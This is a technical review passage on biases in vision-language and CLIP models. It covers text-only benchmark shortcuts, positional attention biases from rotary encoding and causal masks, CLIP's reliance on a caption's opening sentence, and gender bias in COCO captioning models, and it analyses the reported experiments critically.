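Some of that success comes from patterns in the questions. Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark, without the images. On unseen questions from the same benchmark, it beat the leading image models, and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Models may also have memorized some public test questions.

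The method of removing the image affects the result. When the prompt told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks tested. Benchmark designers often use such prompts to filter out questions that don't need a picture, so they probably miss some of these questions.

How much the image helps also varies by subject. Across the ten domains in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, the image raised accuracy by between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points. On 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five models answered correctly without the image, though the share for any single model would be lower.

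Removing the image shows which questions a model can answer without it, but not whether the model uses the image when it has one. Asadi and colleagues don't claim that models never do. A model might still get an answer from the image even if it could have guessed it. Showing a model a green banana and asking its colour would test this directly, because the likely guess is yellow.

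## Preferred positions in the image

Even a model that uses the image may favour some parts of it because of their position. It would then attend more to an object, or answer questions about it more accurately, when the object is in one corner than when it is in another. The language model's position encoding and causal mask could each cause this.

### How a grid becomes a line

A language model takes its input as one sequence, so the software has to put the image patches in order. *Reading Images Like Texts* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, a raster scan, which takes the patches from left to right, one row at a time, starting at the top. For a 4 by 4 grid, the table gives each patch's distance, in tokens, from the first token of a question that directly follows the image.

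| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Row 2 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Row 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Row 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The bottom right patch is nearest the question. In a grid four patches wide, each patch is one step from its neighbour in the same row but four steps from the patch directly below it. The last patch of row 1 and the first patch of row 2 are also one step apart, although they lie on opposite sides of the picture. In LLaVA-1.5's 24 by 24 grid, vertical neighbours are 24 steps apart and the top left patch is 576 steps from the question.

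The image tokens keep information about the layout despite their order, because the vision encoder adds its own position information. When Li and colleagues plotted the position vectors learned by LLaVA-1.5's encoder, the vectors formed distinct rows and columns. But the token order still determines the distances that the language model's attention uses.

### Two ways to favour a position

Most of these language models use rotary position encoding (RoPE). It splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score between a query and a key then depends on their contents and on the distance $r$ between them. If the query and key are identical and every pair has length 1, the score before scaling is

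$$s(r)=\sum_{i=1}^{d/2}\cos(r\,\theta_i),\qquad \theta_i=10000^{-2(i-1)/d}.$$

At distance 0, every cosine is 1. As the distance grows, the pairs' cosines diverge and their sum tends to shrink. Researchers call this long-term decay.

A head with $d=8$ has four pairs, which turn by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 radians per step. In the small grid, the bottom right patch would score 3.54, the bottom left 2.27, the top right 3.17 and the top left 1.00. The top right scores higher than the bottom left despite being nine steps further away, because the fastest pair has made just over two full turns and is nearly back at its starting angle. Real heads have many more pairs, which smooths out such irregularities. A head can also learn queries and keys that match best at some other distance, so RoPE makes a preference for nearby tokens likely but not inevitable.

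The causal mask has two opposite effects. Inside the language model, patches can't attend to later patches, so the bottom right patch can gather more context than the top left one. But every later token can attend to the top left patch, so its content has more routes to the answer. Luo and colleagues relied on this second effect when they moved high-norm patches to the front, and they found it stronger than RoPE's preference for recent tokens. Because the mask could favour either end of the sequence, attributing a bias to it explains little unless we know which effect is at work.

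### Evidence for decay with distance

In *MCA-LLaVA*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) mapped the average information flow from each image token to the instruction in LLaVA-1.5 over 3,000 POPE questions. The flow was dense in the lower right and sparse in most of the rest of the image, as expected from decay. Averaging cancels out the effect of individual objects, but it would not remove a tendency among photographers to put more of interest near the bottom. Such a tendency could explain a preference for the bottom, but hardly one for the right.

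Two other studies found similar patterns. In a model that answers questions about three-dimensional scenes, *C^2ROPE* (2026) reports attention concentrated in the lower right of the image, whose tokens are near the instruction in the sequence. The first image tokens also received high attention, which the paper attributes to attention sinks, so a single map can show both a sink and a distance effect. *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* (2026) examined diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. Their attention to image tokens also fell with distance. Such models generally have no causal mask, so this is some of the better evidence that RoPE contributes to the pattern.

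To counter the decay, Zhao and colleagues renumbered the patches. Each corner of the image gets the coordinates (0, 0), the coordinates grow towards the centre, and a patch's position number is their sum, $\mu=x+y$. In the 4 by 4 grid, the corners get 0, the four central patches get 2 and the other eight get 1. If the question starts at 3, the patches are 1 to 3 positions away from its first token, instead of 1 to 16. In LLaVA-1.5, the scheme reduces the number of distinct image positions from 576 to 23.

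The new numbering puts the centre nearest the question, so it moves the preferred region as well as weakening the preference. An earlier method, *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (2024), numbered the patches in concentric squares for the same purpose. Zhao and colleagues call their measure Manhattan distance, but it differs from the usual count of horizontal and vertical steps between two points, because all four corners share the number 0 and the distance between opposite corners is therefore zero.

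They retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B with this numbering. The share of captions naming an absent object fell from 47.0% to 38.0%, and accuracy on POPE rose from 79.8% to 86.5%. The POPE gain is doubtful, because the same table lists 86.0% for the original model with beam search, which keeps several candidate answers while generating. Beam search should matter little for a yes-or-no answer, so the two baseline figures may come from different set-ups. The caption improvement holds against both baseline figures, since the original model did slightly worse with beam search (51.0%).

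However, Zhao and colleagues changed the causal mask along with the numbering, so that patches attend to one another according to the new positions. Either change could have helped, so the results don't show that decay caused the errors.

### Accuracy in nine positions

If decay determined how well a model uses the image, its answers should be best for objects in the lower right. Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond the Vision Encoder* with 10,000 captioned pictures. They placed each picture in a 3 by 3 grid with eight unrelated ones and asked whether any of the nine matched the caption, repeating the question with the picture in each cell. The table gives accuracy by cell for LLaVA-v1.6-7B, the model with the largest differences.

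| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 75.7% | 77.8% | 71.7% |
| Middle | 71.0% | 65.9% | 68.4% |
| Bottom | 65.9% | 72.4% | 68.8% |

Accuracy was highest in the top row, although it is furthest from the question. Among other models, Qwen3-VL-8B was most accurate at the top right (76.2%) and least accurate at the bottom left (68.0%), while Qwen2.5-VL-7B was most accurate at the bottom left and varied by only about four points. Changing the resolution, and with it the number of image tokens, had little effect on these patterns. These results are evidence against attention decay as the main cause of uneven accuracy, though attention could still decay without affecting the answers much.

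The correct answer was always "yes", so accuracy here is the rate of "yes" answers. This matters little when comparing cells but a great deal when comparing models or training methods.

Zhu, Bai and colleagues also looked for the bias in the vision encoder. They pasted each of 1,000 pictures onto a white background in each of the nine positions and compared the resulting image tokens with the picture's caption. The similarity hardly changed with position. By elimination, they attributed the bias to the causal mask, which prevents early image tokens from gathering context from later ones.

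Their remedy adds the average image token $\bar v$ to every image token, with more added to those that resemble it least:

$$v_i\leftarrow v_i+\lambda\,\big(1-\cos(v_i,\bar v)\big)\,\bar v .$$

After light fine-tuning, LLaVA-v1.6's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 80.8%, and the variance between positions fell from 14.9 to 8.1. In InternVL3-8B, the variance barely changed (2.8 to 2.6). The comparison models were not fine-tuned this way, and the fine-tuning alone might have made a model more likely to say yes. The researchers also did not change the mask, so their support for the causal explanation is indirect.

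### Changing the mask between images

Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, did change the mask. They gave models up to 20 pictures with one question, such as how many cats there are, and asked for a separate answer for each picture. They shuffled the pictures to measure accuracy by position. With 20 pictures, OpenFlamingo answered correctly 36.8% of the time for the first picture and 50.2% for the last, compared with 34.5% for guessing. The other open models also did better on later pictures, while GPT-4o did worst on those in the middle.

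In the open models, an image can normally attend to earlier images but not to later ones. Without retraining, Tian and colleagues tried either blocking attention between images or allowing it in both directions, while keeping the ordinary causal mask for text. Both changes made accuracy more even across positions, but they also lowered accuracy, more so when attention between images was blocked. They conclude that causal attention between images is the "primary source" of position bias.

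The experiment shows that the mask contributes to the bias, because the bias shrank while RoPE stayed the same, but it doesn't show that the mask contributes more than RoPE. Tian and colleagues deliberately left the position encoding unchanged because models need the order of frames to understand video, so the experiment can't compare the two effects. Some of the reduction in bias may also have come from the model using later pictures less well, which would narrow the gap even if it used the earlier ones no better.

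A milder version, which blends the causal and two-way masks in every second layer, avoids much of this damage. With this change, the final layer's attention spread more evenly over the pictures. On BLINK, a set of visual reasoning tasks, the share of Idefics2's answers that differed between its best and worst picture orders fell from 41.6% to 12.4%, and its average accuracy rose from 46.9% to 48.6%.

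These findings may not apply to positions within a single image, because the vision encoder lets all the patches exchange information before the causal mask applies. Separate images are usually encoded independently, so the first one reaches the language model without any context from the others. To separate the effects of position numbering and the causal mask within an image, one could train four versions of a model, changing neither, only the numbering, only the mask, or both.

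### Which picture comes first in a description

In *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2025), Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues put two pictures side by side and asked models to "Describe the image". They showed each of 50 pairs in both arrangements so that the pictures' content could not favour one side. Qwen2.5-VL-7B described the left picture first in 97% of cases, and so did AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, a right-to-left language.

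Chaudhary and colleagues take the Arabic result as evidence that reading direction is not the main cause, and they suspect the models' architecture. They acknowledge that AIN started from an existing model, so its bias may predate the Arabic training. They also checked the annotator instructions for two large datasets, PixMo and Visual Genome, and found no rule to start on the left. But annotators may have started there anyway, and nobody counted how often they did.

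The 97% figure describes the order of the text, and the study didn't measure attention. A model could attend equally to both pictures and still begin with the left one, as many people would. The result also doesn't fit RoPE decay well. In the 4 by 4 grid, patches in the left half are on average 9.5 steps from the question and those in the right half 7.5, so decay would slightly favour the right. The order can still matter, for instance because CLIP tends to give more weight to what a caption mentions first.

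According to the study's abstract, the preference holds across architectures, but only these two models received the neutral prompt. For seven models, Chaudhary and colleagues instead compared the lengths of descriptions written from left to right and from right to left. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average when going from left to right, and GPT-5 Nano only 3 more. On pairs of dense screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote 180 fewer when going from left to right. Total length doesn't show which picture got more of the text, so it is weak evidence of a preference for one side.

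A better test would be to ask the model the same question about each side separately and compare its accuracy. Attention maps from when the model writes its first noun could show whether it had attended little to the right-hand picture until then.

### A picture with nothing in it

A blank image has no content that might justify uneven attention. In *Mitigating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models via Adaptive Attention Calibration*, Fazli, Wei and Zhu (2025) gave InstructBLIP a black image and asked for a description. They used the gradient-based method of Chefer and colleagues to trace each token's relevance through all the layers. Fewer than 10% of the image tokens received more than 50% of the relevance. White images and random noise gave almost the same distribution.

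A black picture has no object to attend to, so this supports the idea that the preference is built into the model. It doesn't show whether the preference comes from RoPE, the mask, attention sinks or training. For example, a model that learned from photographs to attend to the centre would also do so with a black picture.

InstructBLIP uses a component called a Q-former to condense the image into a small set of tokens, each of which can draw on any part of it, so the skew found in this model doesn't identify a region of the image. Fazli and colleagues also found a strong skew in LLaVA-1.5, whose image tokens do correspond to patches.

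They used the blank image to correct the attention itself. For each head, they record the weights $V_{\text{blank}}$ that the last token of the prompt gives to the image tokens. When a real picture arrives, they multiply its weights $V$ by factors proportional to $1/V_{\text{blank}}$, which gives $V_u$, and mix the result with the original:

$$V_s=(1-\beta)\,V+\beta\,V_u .$$

With $\beta=1$, the blank picture itself would get an even map. (The published scaling preserves the sum of the factors, not the sum of the attention, so taken literally it would also reduce the image's total share.)

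A second step boosts attention to the image when the model is unsure of its next word. In LLaVA-1.5, this step and the correction together cut the share of captions naming an absent object from 55.2% to 39.2%. The captions became about a fifth shorter but mentioned as many of the objects present. Setting $\beta$ to 0.9 or higher often impaired the text, and so did correcting all 32 layers instead of the first ten. The model seems to need some of its uneven attention, as in the experiments with sinks.

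### The same picture with another question

Song and Yoo (2026) kept the picture the same and changed the prompt in *SAGE: Sink-Aware Guided Emphasis for Visual Grounding in Vision-Language Decoders* (unrelated to Shukla and Kira's method of the same name). Their three prompts for a café scene asked for the price of an espresso, the time, and a description of the scene. In the early and final layers, nearly the same regions were bright for all three. In the middle layers, attention moved to the menu board for the price and to the clock for the time, and it spread out for the description.

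To measure this, Song and Yoo took the 5% of image tokens that received the most attention under each prompt. They calculated the overlap between two sets as the number of tokens in both divided by the number in at least one. LLaVA-1.5 has 576 image tokens, so each set has about 29. If two sets share 20 tokens, the overlap is 20/38, or 0.53, while random sets would average about 0.03. In LLaVA-1.5, the overlap was lowest at layer 24, about three quarters of the way through, so "middle" is only a rough guide to which layer's map to use.

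The middle-layer result supports grounding, because only the prompt changed and the attention followed it. In the other layers, the fixed regions show that attention there is insensitive to the prompt, but not necessarily that it prefers a position. Because of the causal mask, the image tokens' keys are the same for every question, so an attention sink on a plain wall would stay bright, and a conspicuous object might too. When the map is compared with one from a blank picture, a cell that is bright in both probably reflects position, while one that is bright only in the real picture depends on its content.

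Song and Yoo also tested whether redirecting attention affects the answers. At layer 24, they raised the attention scores of image tokens in a region selected by another vision model and lowered the rest. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 44.0% to 54.6% on TextVQA and from 57.1% to 62.3% on GQA. With random regions of the same size, accuracy was 43.1% and 57.0%. Where the model attends therefore affects its accuracy, at least when the edit is this strong. The edit multiplies the ratio of the attention weight on a token inside the region to that on a token outside by $e^7$, or about 1,100.

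The random regions did surprisingly little harm, given that they must often have suppressed the evidence. The unedited model may get little from the image at that layer, or other layers may compensate. Very early layers were much more fragile. Applying the edit to layers 1, 2 and 3 together reduced TextVQA accuracy to 1.1%. Disrupting the fixed pattern in those layers can therefore ruin the answer, even though the pattern may not depend on the question.

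### What subtracting a blank map can correct

A simple way to clean an attention map is to subtract the map of a blank image. This removes a bright spot that has the same weight in every image, such as a sink that always forms on the same patch. It works less well for a position preference, because position adds to the score before the softmax, and the exponential turns that addition into a multiplication of the weight.

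Suppose position alone gives patch A twice the weight of patch B, so that they get attention weights of 0.02 and 0.01 in a blank image. In a photograph where both are equally relevant, they might get 0.08 and 0.04. Subtracting the blank map leaves 0.06 and 0.03, so A still looks twice as important. Dividing by the blank map gives 4 for both, but it also magnifies noise wherever the blank map is close to zero.

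Neither operation removes sinks whose positions vary between images, such as high-norm patches, because a blank image can't show where they will appear in a photograph. It also can't show preferences for particular kinds of object.

Correcting the finished map also leaves the model's computation unchanged. If the model used information from a patch that is always bright, the corrected map will not show this. Hiding the patch from the model would show whether the answer depended on it.

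## CLIP and the opening sentence of the caption

*CLIP Is Shortsighted* (Lavoie, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) traces part of an attention bias in CLIP's text encoder to a pattern in the training data. Long captions usually open with a sentence that summarizes the image, and CLIP models fine-tuned on such captions rely heavily on that sentence and on early tokens in general. The paper studies this with an attention plot, altered captions and retraining. This attention is between the caption's tokens, since the text encoder never receives the image.

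### How a summary becomes a shortcut

CLIP's training is contrastive. At each step, the two encoders turn $N$ captions and their $N$ images into vectors, and the loss falls as each caption becomes more similar to its own image than to the others. With $a_i$ as the vector of caption $i$ and $b_i$ as that of its image, the loss is

$$\mathcal L=-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_i)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(\mathrm{sim}(a_i,b_j)/\tau)},$$

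plus a matching term that compares each image with all the captions. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly small differences in similarity count.

The caption only has to single out its image from the others in the batch. Suppose there are 256 images, $\tau$ is 0.01, and the opening sentence alone has a similarity of 0.30 with the right image and 0.15 with each of the others. The right image's term is then $e^{15}$, or about 3.3 million, times as large as any other, and the loss is about 0.00008. The rest of the caption may add detail about the scene, but using it could hardly lower the loss further.

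The original CLIP couldn't process most long captions in full because its text encoder accepts only 77 tokens. In *Long-CLIP*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) also found that retrieval improved very little once a caption exceeded 20 tokens. They attributed this to the short captions in CLIP's original training, which left the vectors for later positions poorly trained. They kept the first 20 position vectors and interpolated the other 57 into 228, for a total of 248 positions.

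Long-CLIP fine-tunes CLIP on about a million images from ShareGPT4V, whose machine-written captions average 169 tokens. One training target matches the image with the full caption. The other matches a simplified image vector with the caption's first sentence, which serves as a short summary. The second target protects performance on short captions, but it also gives the opening sentence extra weight, because that sentence appears in both targets.

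Lavoie and colleagues found that Long-CLIP's average similarity between an image and its own caption was 0.320 with only the opening sentence and 0.308 with the whole caption. This is consistent with a shortcut, but retrieval also depends on similarity to the wrong images, which these averages don't include.

### The attention plot

CLIP's text encoder takes its output from the end-of-text token, so Lavoie and colleagues plotted that token's attention to every earlier position in the last layer. They averaged the scores before the softmax over the captions in DOCCI, a set of 5,000 photographs with detailed descriptions. At each position, they included only captions long enough to reach it. In Long-CLIP, the scores were highest for early tokens and fell steadily after about the tenth position.

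The plot leaves out the start-of-text token, which receives 35% to 40% of the attention after the softmax, much like the attention sinks in language models. The right-hand end of the curve is noisy because few captions are that long. A second plot, made after the softmax, showed a similar decline. Raw scores by themselves could mislead, because adding the same amount to every score in a caption changes the average but not the attention weights.

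In DOCCI, the summary takes up roughly the first 25 tokens, so the early peak could reflect either its position or its content. To separate the two, Lavoie and colleagues swapped the first and fourth sentences and redrew the plot. The earliest tokens still had much higher scores than the rest, which suggests that position matters. Content matters too, because scores between tokens 50 and 100, where the summary now was, rose by about 0.2, enough to raise a token's weight by 22% relative to one whose score had not changed.

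Even a flat curve would not prove that the model uses all sentences equally, because CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask, and by the last layer the vectors of later words can contain much of the information from the opening sentence.

### Moving and removing sentences

To test whether sentence order affects retrieval, Lavoie and colleagues gave Long-CLIP original and altered DOCCI captions and recorded the share for which the right image ranked first. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered this share by 9.7 percentage points, and removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1.

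The swap is better evidence of a bias than removing the summary, because the caption keeps all its words. Removing the summary takes away information, so even a model with no preference for early text should do worse. The swap can still separate a word such as "it" from the thing it refers to, which might do some harm in any model.

Models that had never trained on long captions showed similar effects. Lavoie and colleagues shortened each caption to its first two sentences, which average 47 CLIP tokens, and used images to retrieve the captions. Swapping the two sentences lowered the scores of all four models. SigLIP2, a Google model with a different training loss, lost the most, 8.5 points. The effect varies with the dataset. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 city scenes, the same swap changed OpenAI's CLIP by only +0.1 points for finding images and −1.3 for finding captions. Many of these pictures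 probably have similar summaries, so the second sentence is more useful for telling them apart. Removing that sentence lowered CLIP's caption retrieval score by 21.5 points on Urban1k and 9.5 on DOCCI.

Another test put one to five copies of "This is a photo." before the two sentences, which moves the informative words later without changing their order. Retrieval got worse in every model, and SigLIP and SigLIP2 dropped sharply after only one or two copies. Five copies bring an average caption close to or past SigLIP's 64-token limit, so truncation may explain some of the later decline. Truncation is unlikely to explain the early drop, because an average caption still fits with one or two copies.

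### Training without the summary

To weaken the shortcut, Lavoie and colleagues changed the short caption in Long-CLIP's second target. They removed the opening sentence, picked a random number of the remaining sentences, shuffled them, and added a random amount of padding in front. A six-sentence caption might be reduced to its fourth and second sentences, starting at position 40. The resulting model, DeBias-CLIP, has no extra trainable parameters.

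The full caption, including its summary, remains the other target. The total loss is $\lambda\mathcal L^{\text{short}}+(1-\lambda)\mathcal L^{\text{long}}$, where $\lambda$ is the weight of the short caption. The best balance between short and long captions came from $\lambda=0.1$, which gives the full caption a weight of 0.9.

The next table shows the percentage of captions for which the base-size model ranked the right image first, as the changes were added one at a time. COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, and Urban1k and DOCCI have long ones.

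| Training | COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4 | 34.1 | 79.5 | 71.4 |
| Long-CLIP, three passes | 40.6 | 33.9 | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Summary removed from the short caption | 42.2 | 35.7 | 92.6 | 80.9 |
| Sentences also sampled | 41.9 | 35.8 | 92.5 | 80.8 |
| Padding also added | 43.0 | 36.6 | 93.0 | 79.7 |

Longer training accounts for 3.8 points of the gain on DOCCI. Removing the summary adds another 5.7 there and 9.9 on Urban1k. Sampling changes little, and padding mainly helps with short captions. (The main results list 80.0 rather than 79.7 for the full method on DOCCI.)

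Removing the summary also put more of the later sentences into the short caption, so the table can't separate the two effects. An experiment with SmartCLIP, another model for long captions, separates them better. SmartCLIP normally trains on the first few sentences of each caption, cutting it off at a random point. When Lavoie and colleagues started from the second sentence instead, the score rose from 87.4% to 90.1% on Urban1k and from 78.0% to 79.7% on DOCCI. Removing the random cut as well, so that the model trained on everything after the first sentence, raised the scores to 92.5% and 81.8%. Both omitting the summary and adding later text seem to help. The test captions still opened with a summary, so training without one did not prevent the model from using it.

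DeBias-CLIP beat the other models trained on ShareGPT4V in nearly all the long-caption comparisons, but it doesn't lead the field. *MulCLIP* (2026) lists 84.8% on DOCCI for FG-CLIP, whose image encoder is the same size.

Retraining also made the model less sensitive to sentence order. Swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the base-size model's score by 9.7 points before retraining and by 3.5 points after. The table shows the larger models' results on DOCCI, again for finding images. TULIP is a long-caption model that encodes relative positions with RoPE.

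| Model | First and fourth sentences swapped | First sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | −8.7 points | −18.3 points |
| TULIP | −7.3 | −16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | −6.9 | −15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | −2.0 | −12.1 |

All four models received the same altered captions, so broken references between sentences can't easily explain why Long-CLIP lost four times as much as DeBias-CLIP from the swap. Even DeBias-CLIP lost 12.1 points when the summary was removed (second column), which suggests that much of that drop comes from lost information.

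The attention curve also became much flatter, with no steady decline in later positions, though the earliest tokens kept an advantage. The choice of training text therefore affects both attention and retrieval. But retraining also changed the rest of the network, so the flatter attention may not have caused the better retrieval.

Michail, Schuhmacher and colleagues (*Attention Calibration for Position-Fair Dense Retrieval*, 2026) edited attention directly in text-only models that turn a passage into one vector. They divided each passage into blocks of 128 tokens and evened out the output token's attention across the blocks. In Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a half-strength edit in the second half of the layers raised the retrieval score from 65.6 to 75.6 when the relevant text was in the last third of the passage, but lowered it from 88.5 to 83.5 when the relevant text was in the first third.

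Editing only the last layer of that model left the score for the last third at 65.6, even at full strength. In another model, BGE-M3, the same edit raised it from 71.9 to 74.1. The attention shown in a last-layer plot, like the one for Long-CLIP, can therefore affect the score much more in one model than in another.

### Short captions, stretched positions and other causes

CLIP and SigLIP already favoured early text before anyone fine-tuned them on long captions, so the summaries in ShareGPT4V can't have created the preference. A likely source is the short captions in the original training, which always fill the first positions and seldom reach the later ones. *CLIP Under the Microscope* (2025) also found that CLIP's text encoder favours the first object a caption mentions, and used LAION, a large collection of web images and captions, to trace this to the training process. Fine-tuning on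 long captions that start with a summary would then do little to weaken the preference. After the DeBias-CLIP training, SigLIP and SigLIP2 still lost 6.1 and 6.5 points from the swap, which suggests that some of the original preference remained.

Stretching the position vectors is a weaker explanation. The unstretched models also have the bias, and DeBias-CLIP has much less of it than Long-CLIP despite using the same stretching. TULIP replaces these vectors with RoPE and still does worse when the summary moves. Averaging all the output tokens instead of using the end-of-text token did not help. The swap then caused a loss of 11.0 points, compared with 10.4 in the ordinary version. A causal mask can't be necessary for the bias, because SigLIP's text encoder doesn't have one.

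Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, separated content from position in a different way. They cut each Urban1k caption into six segments, kept one, replaced the rest with padding, and moved the remaining segment through all six positions. Whichever segment they kept, Long-CLIP found the right image most often when that segment came first. When they kept the caption's opening segment, the success rate was 58.1% with it in the first position and 27.8% with it in the last.

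They also retrained Long-CLIP on captions with the sentences in random order. The opening segment then scored 58.1% at the start and 38.2% at the end, so the drop shrank from 30.3 points to 19.9. Some of the drop remained because sentence order was not its only cause. Every shuffled caption still begins at the first position and only the longer ones reach the last, so early positions continued to get more training. The padding in DeBias-CLIP addresses this imbalance in training.

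In the same test, TULIP's score for the opening segment fell from 66% in the first position to 6.5% in the third, while Long-CLIP's fell from 58.2% to 48.5%. Wu and Albreiki conclude that the type of position encoding strongly affects the bias. But the two models also differ in size and training, and ordinary captions don't begin with a run of padding. TULIP's score fell much less when real sentences changed places, which suggests that the padding exaggerated the effect, although Wu and Albreiki report similar trends with meaningless filler text.

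Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, ran a more controlled test of the effect of training data, using text-only retrieval. They fine-tuned eight models on questions whose answers lay at the beginning, middle or end of a document. The models differed in their masks, position encodings and ways of producing the output vector, but each came to favour the position where its training answers lay. Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.672 on answers near the start of a passage when its training answers were at the beginning, and 0.415 when they were at the end. On answers late in the passage, it scored 0.407 and 0.702 respectively.

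Training equally on all three positions reduced the models' sensitivity to position by 56% to 87%, though some of their original tendencies remained. Repeating this design with CLIP would mean training on the same captions with the summary at the beginning, middle or end, and varying the padding so that all positions are used equally.

Yu and colleagues also found that models with the bias can score higher on ordinary benchmarks. On FEVER, where most of the evidence comes early, models trained on beginnings averaged 0.491, compared with 0.357 for those with balanced training. Similarly, captions in the usual long-caption benchmarks for CLIP open with a summary, so a model can do well on them while making poor use of later sentences.

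### The image encoder

A regularity in the data doesn't always produce a matching preference. Wu and Albreiki found that the central region of photographs was the most useful for retrieval. But when they divided images into seven segments and moved one segment at a time around a plain background, Long-CLIP generally did best with five of the seven when they were at the beginning or end of the image.

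Training with captions seems to contribute to this pattern. A ResNet-50, a convolutional network rather than a transformer, showed no clear preference when trained only to classify images, but favoured the beginning and end when trained as part of CLIP.

In *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?*, Chew, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a preference for the centre instead. They showed models photographs of two objects, such as a pot and a chair, and asked them to choose the description that named both. The base-size OpenAI CLIP was right 62.9% of the time when the smaller object was near the centre and 31.9% when it was not. The gap was much smaller, at 19.1% against 15.7%, when the researchers pasted single objects of a fixed size onto textured backgrounds. Competition between the two objects or differences in their visible size may therefore explain much of the first gap.

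The class token's attention in the last layer was also concentrated on the centre, while other tokens still attended to objects near the edge. Chew and colleagues set the class token's attention to itself to zero and rescaled its remaining attention weights. Accuracy on off-centre objects in the photographs rose from 31.9% to 49.2%, but on the pasted objects it stayed at 15.7%. The rescaling multiplies the weights of all patches by the same factor, so the centre still receives more attention than the edges. The improvement therefore shows that the class token benefits from more image content in these photographs, but not whether its preference for the centre caused the errors.

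## Gender words in captions and common answers in question answering

If most snowboarders in a captioning model's training photographs are men, the model can write "man" based on the snowboard alone. Researchers began using heatmaps to check for this kind of bias before multimodal transformers became common. Later work on question answering found that training can improve both a model's heatmap and its accuracy without the better heatmap causing the better answers.

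### Men, women and objects in COCO

The captioning studies used COCO, a collection of photographs with five human-written captions each. For *Women also Snowboard*, Hendricks, Burns and colleagues (2018) used a part of COCO with about three images of men for every image of a woman. They labelled an image "woman" if at least one caption contained that word and none contained "man", and applied the reverse rule for "man". The labels therefore record how annotators saw people, not how the people identify.

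In *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems*, Tang, Du and colleagues (2021) calculated how often each of COCO's 80 object categories appeared with men rather than women. The average was 65%, and 90% of the objects appeared more often with men. The average mostly reflects the larger number of men in the dataset. A model can learn more from the differences between objects. For example, a surfboard suggests a man much more strongly than an umbrella does.

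Some of the gender labels are guesses based on the surroundings. Bhargava's thesis, *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019), found captions that call an unrecognisable motorcyclist a man and an unrecognisable figure under a red umbrella a woman. Annotators also disagreed. In 77 images, four captions described a woman and one a man, while the reverse happened in only 47, although COCO has more images of men. Training on such captions rewards a model for guessing gender from context, and a test with the same kind of labels can count those guesses as correct.

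### Does the heatmap peak on the person?

Hendricks and colleagues built on Show and Tell, a captioning model in which a convolutional network processes the image and an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, generates the caption. The model has no attention mechanism, so they made heatmaps in two other ways. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of a word's score to find which features in the last convolutional layer supported that word, and produces an 8 by 8 map. For the occlusion map, they blacked out one cell of a 10 by 10 grid at a time and recorded how much the probability of "man" or "woman" fell.

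The maps were scored with the pointing game, which counts a hit when a map's brightest point lies inside the person's outline. The model was given the correct caption for this test, so each map shows the evidence for the correct gender word, even if the model would have written the other one.

Their correction, called Equalizer, adds two losses. For the first, they hide the person and penalise any difference between the probabilities of the two words. The second applies to the full image. When the correct word is "woman", it is

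$$F=\frac{p(\text{man})}{p(\text{woman})+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If the model gives "woman" 0.5, "man" 0.2 and "person" 0.3, the loss is about 0.4. The model can lower it without giving up "person", which is useful when the image is unclear.

The table shows the share of captions with the wrong gender word, on the original test images and on a set with 500 images of each gender. The last two columns give the pointing results on the second set.

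| Training | Errors, original set | Errors, equal numbers | Grad-CAM hits | Occlusion hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random point | – | – | 21.0% | 21.3% |
| Ordinary | 12.8% | 19.3% | 37.0% | 42.8% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 12.9% | 18.3% | 35.8% | 45.3% |
| Hidden-person loss only | 12.4% | 17.4% | 40.4% | 47.8% |
| Full-image loss only | 7.6% | 10.1% | 43.8% | 51.1% |
| Both losses (Equalizer) | 7.0% | 8.1% | 47.5% | 53.7% |

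Most of the improvement came from the full-image loss, which does not use the person's location. Even with both losses, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map missed the person more than half the time. Training on equal numbers of men and women hardly helped, probably because it did not remove the associations between gender and particular objects.

Equalizer also used neutral words more often, which lowers the error rate even if the model is no better at recognizing gender. This explains only part of the drop in errors for women, because among captions of women that used a gendered word, the share with the wrong one also fell, from 42% to 18%. For men, that share rose slightly, from 5% to 7%. The share of men correctly called men fell from 75% to 59%, because the model more often used a neutral word instead.

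In the preprint of the same study, Burns, Hendricks and colleagues (2018) report a more direct test of context. They masked the people in the test images and counted the gender words the models still wrote. Without visible people, the two genders should come up about equally often. Equalizer wrote male words 1.98 times as often as female ones, and the version with only the full-image loss 3.45 times as often. The ratio was higher still with ordinary training. So the hidden-person loss did reduce the reliance on context, though it had little effect on errors by itself. (The preprint gives a lower error rate for that version than the published paper, 9.6% instead of 12.4%, so the size of the effect is uncertain.)

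### Guiding attention in a captioning model

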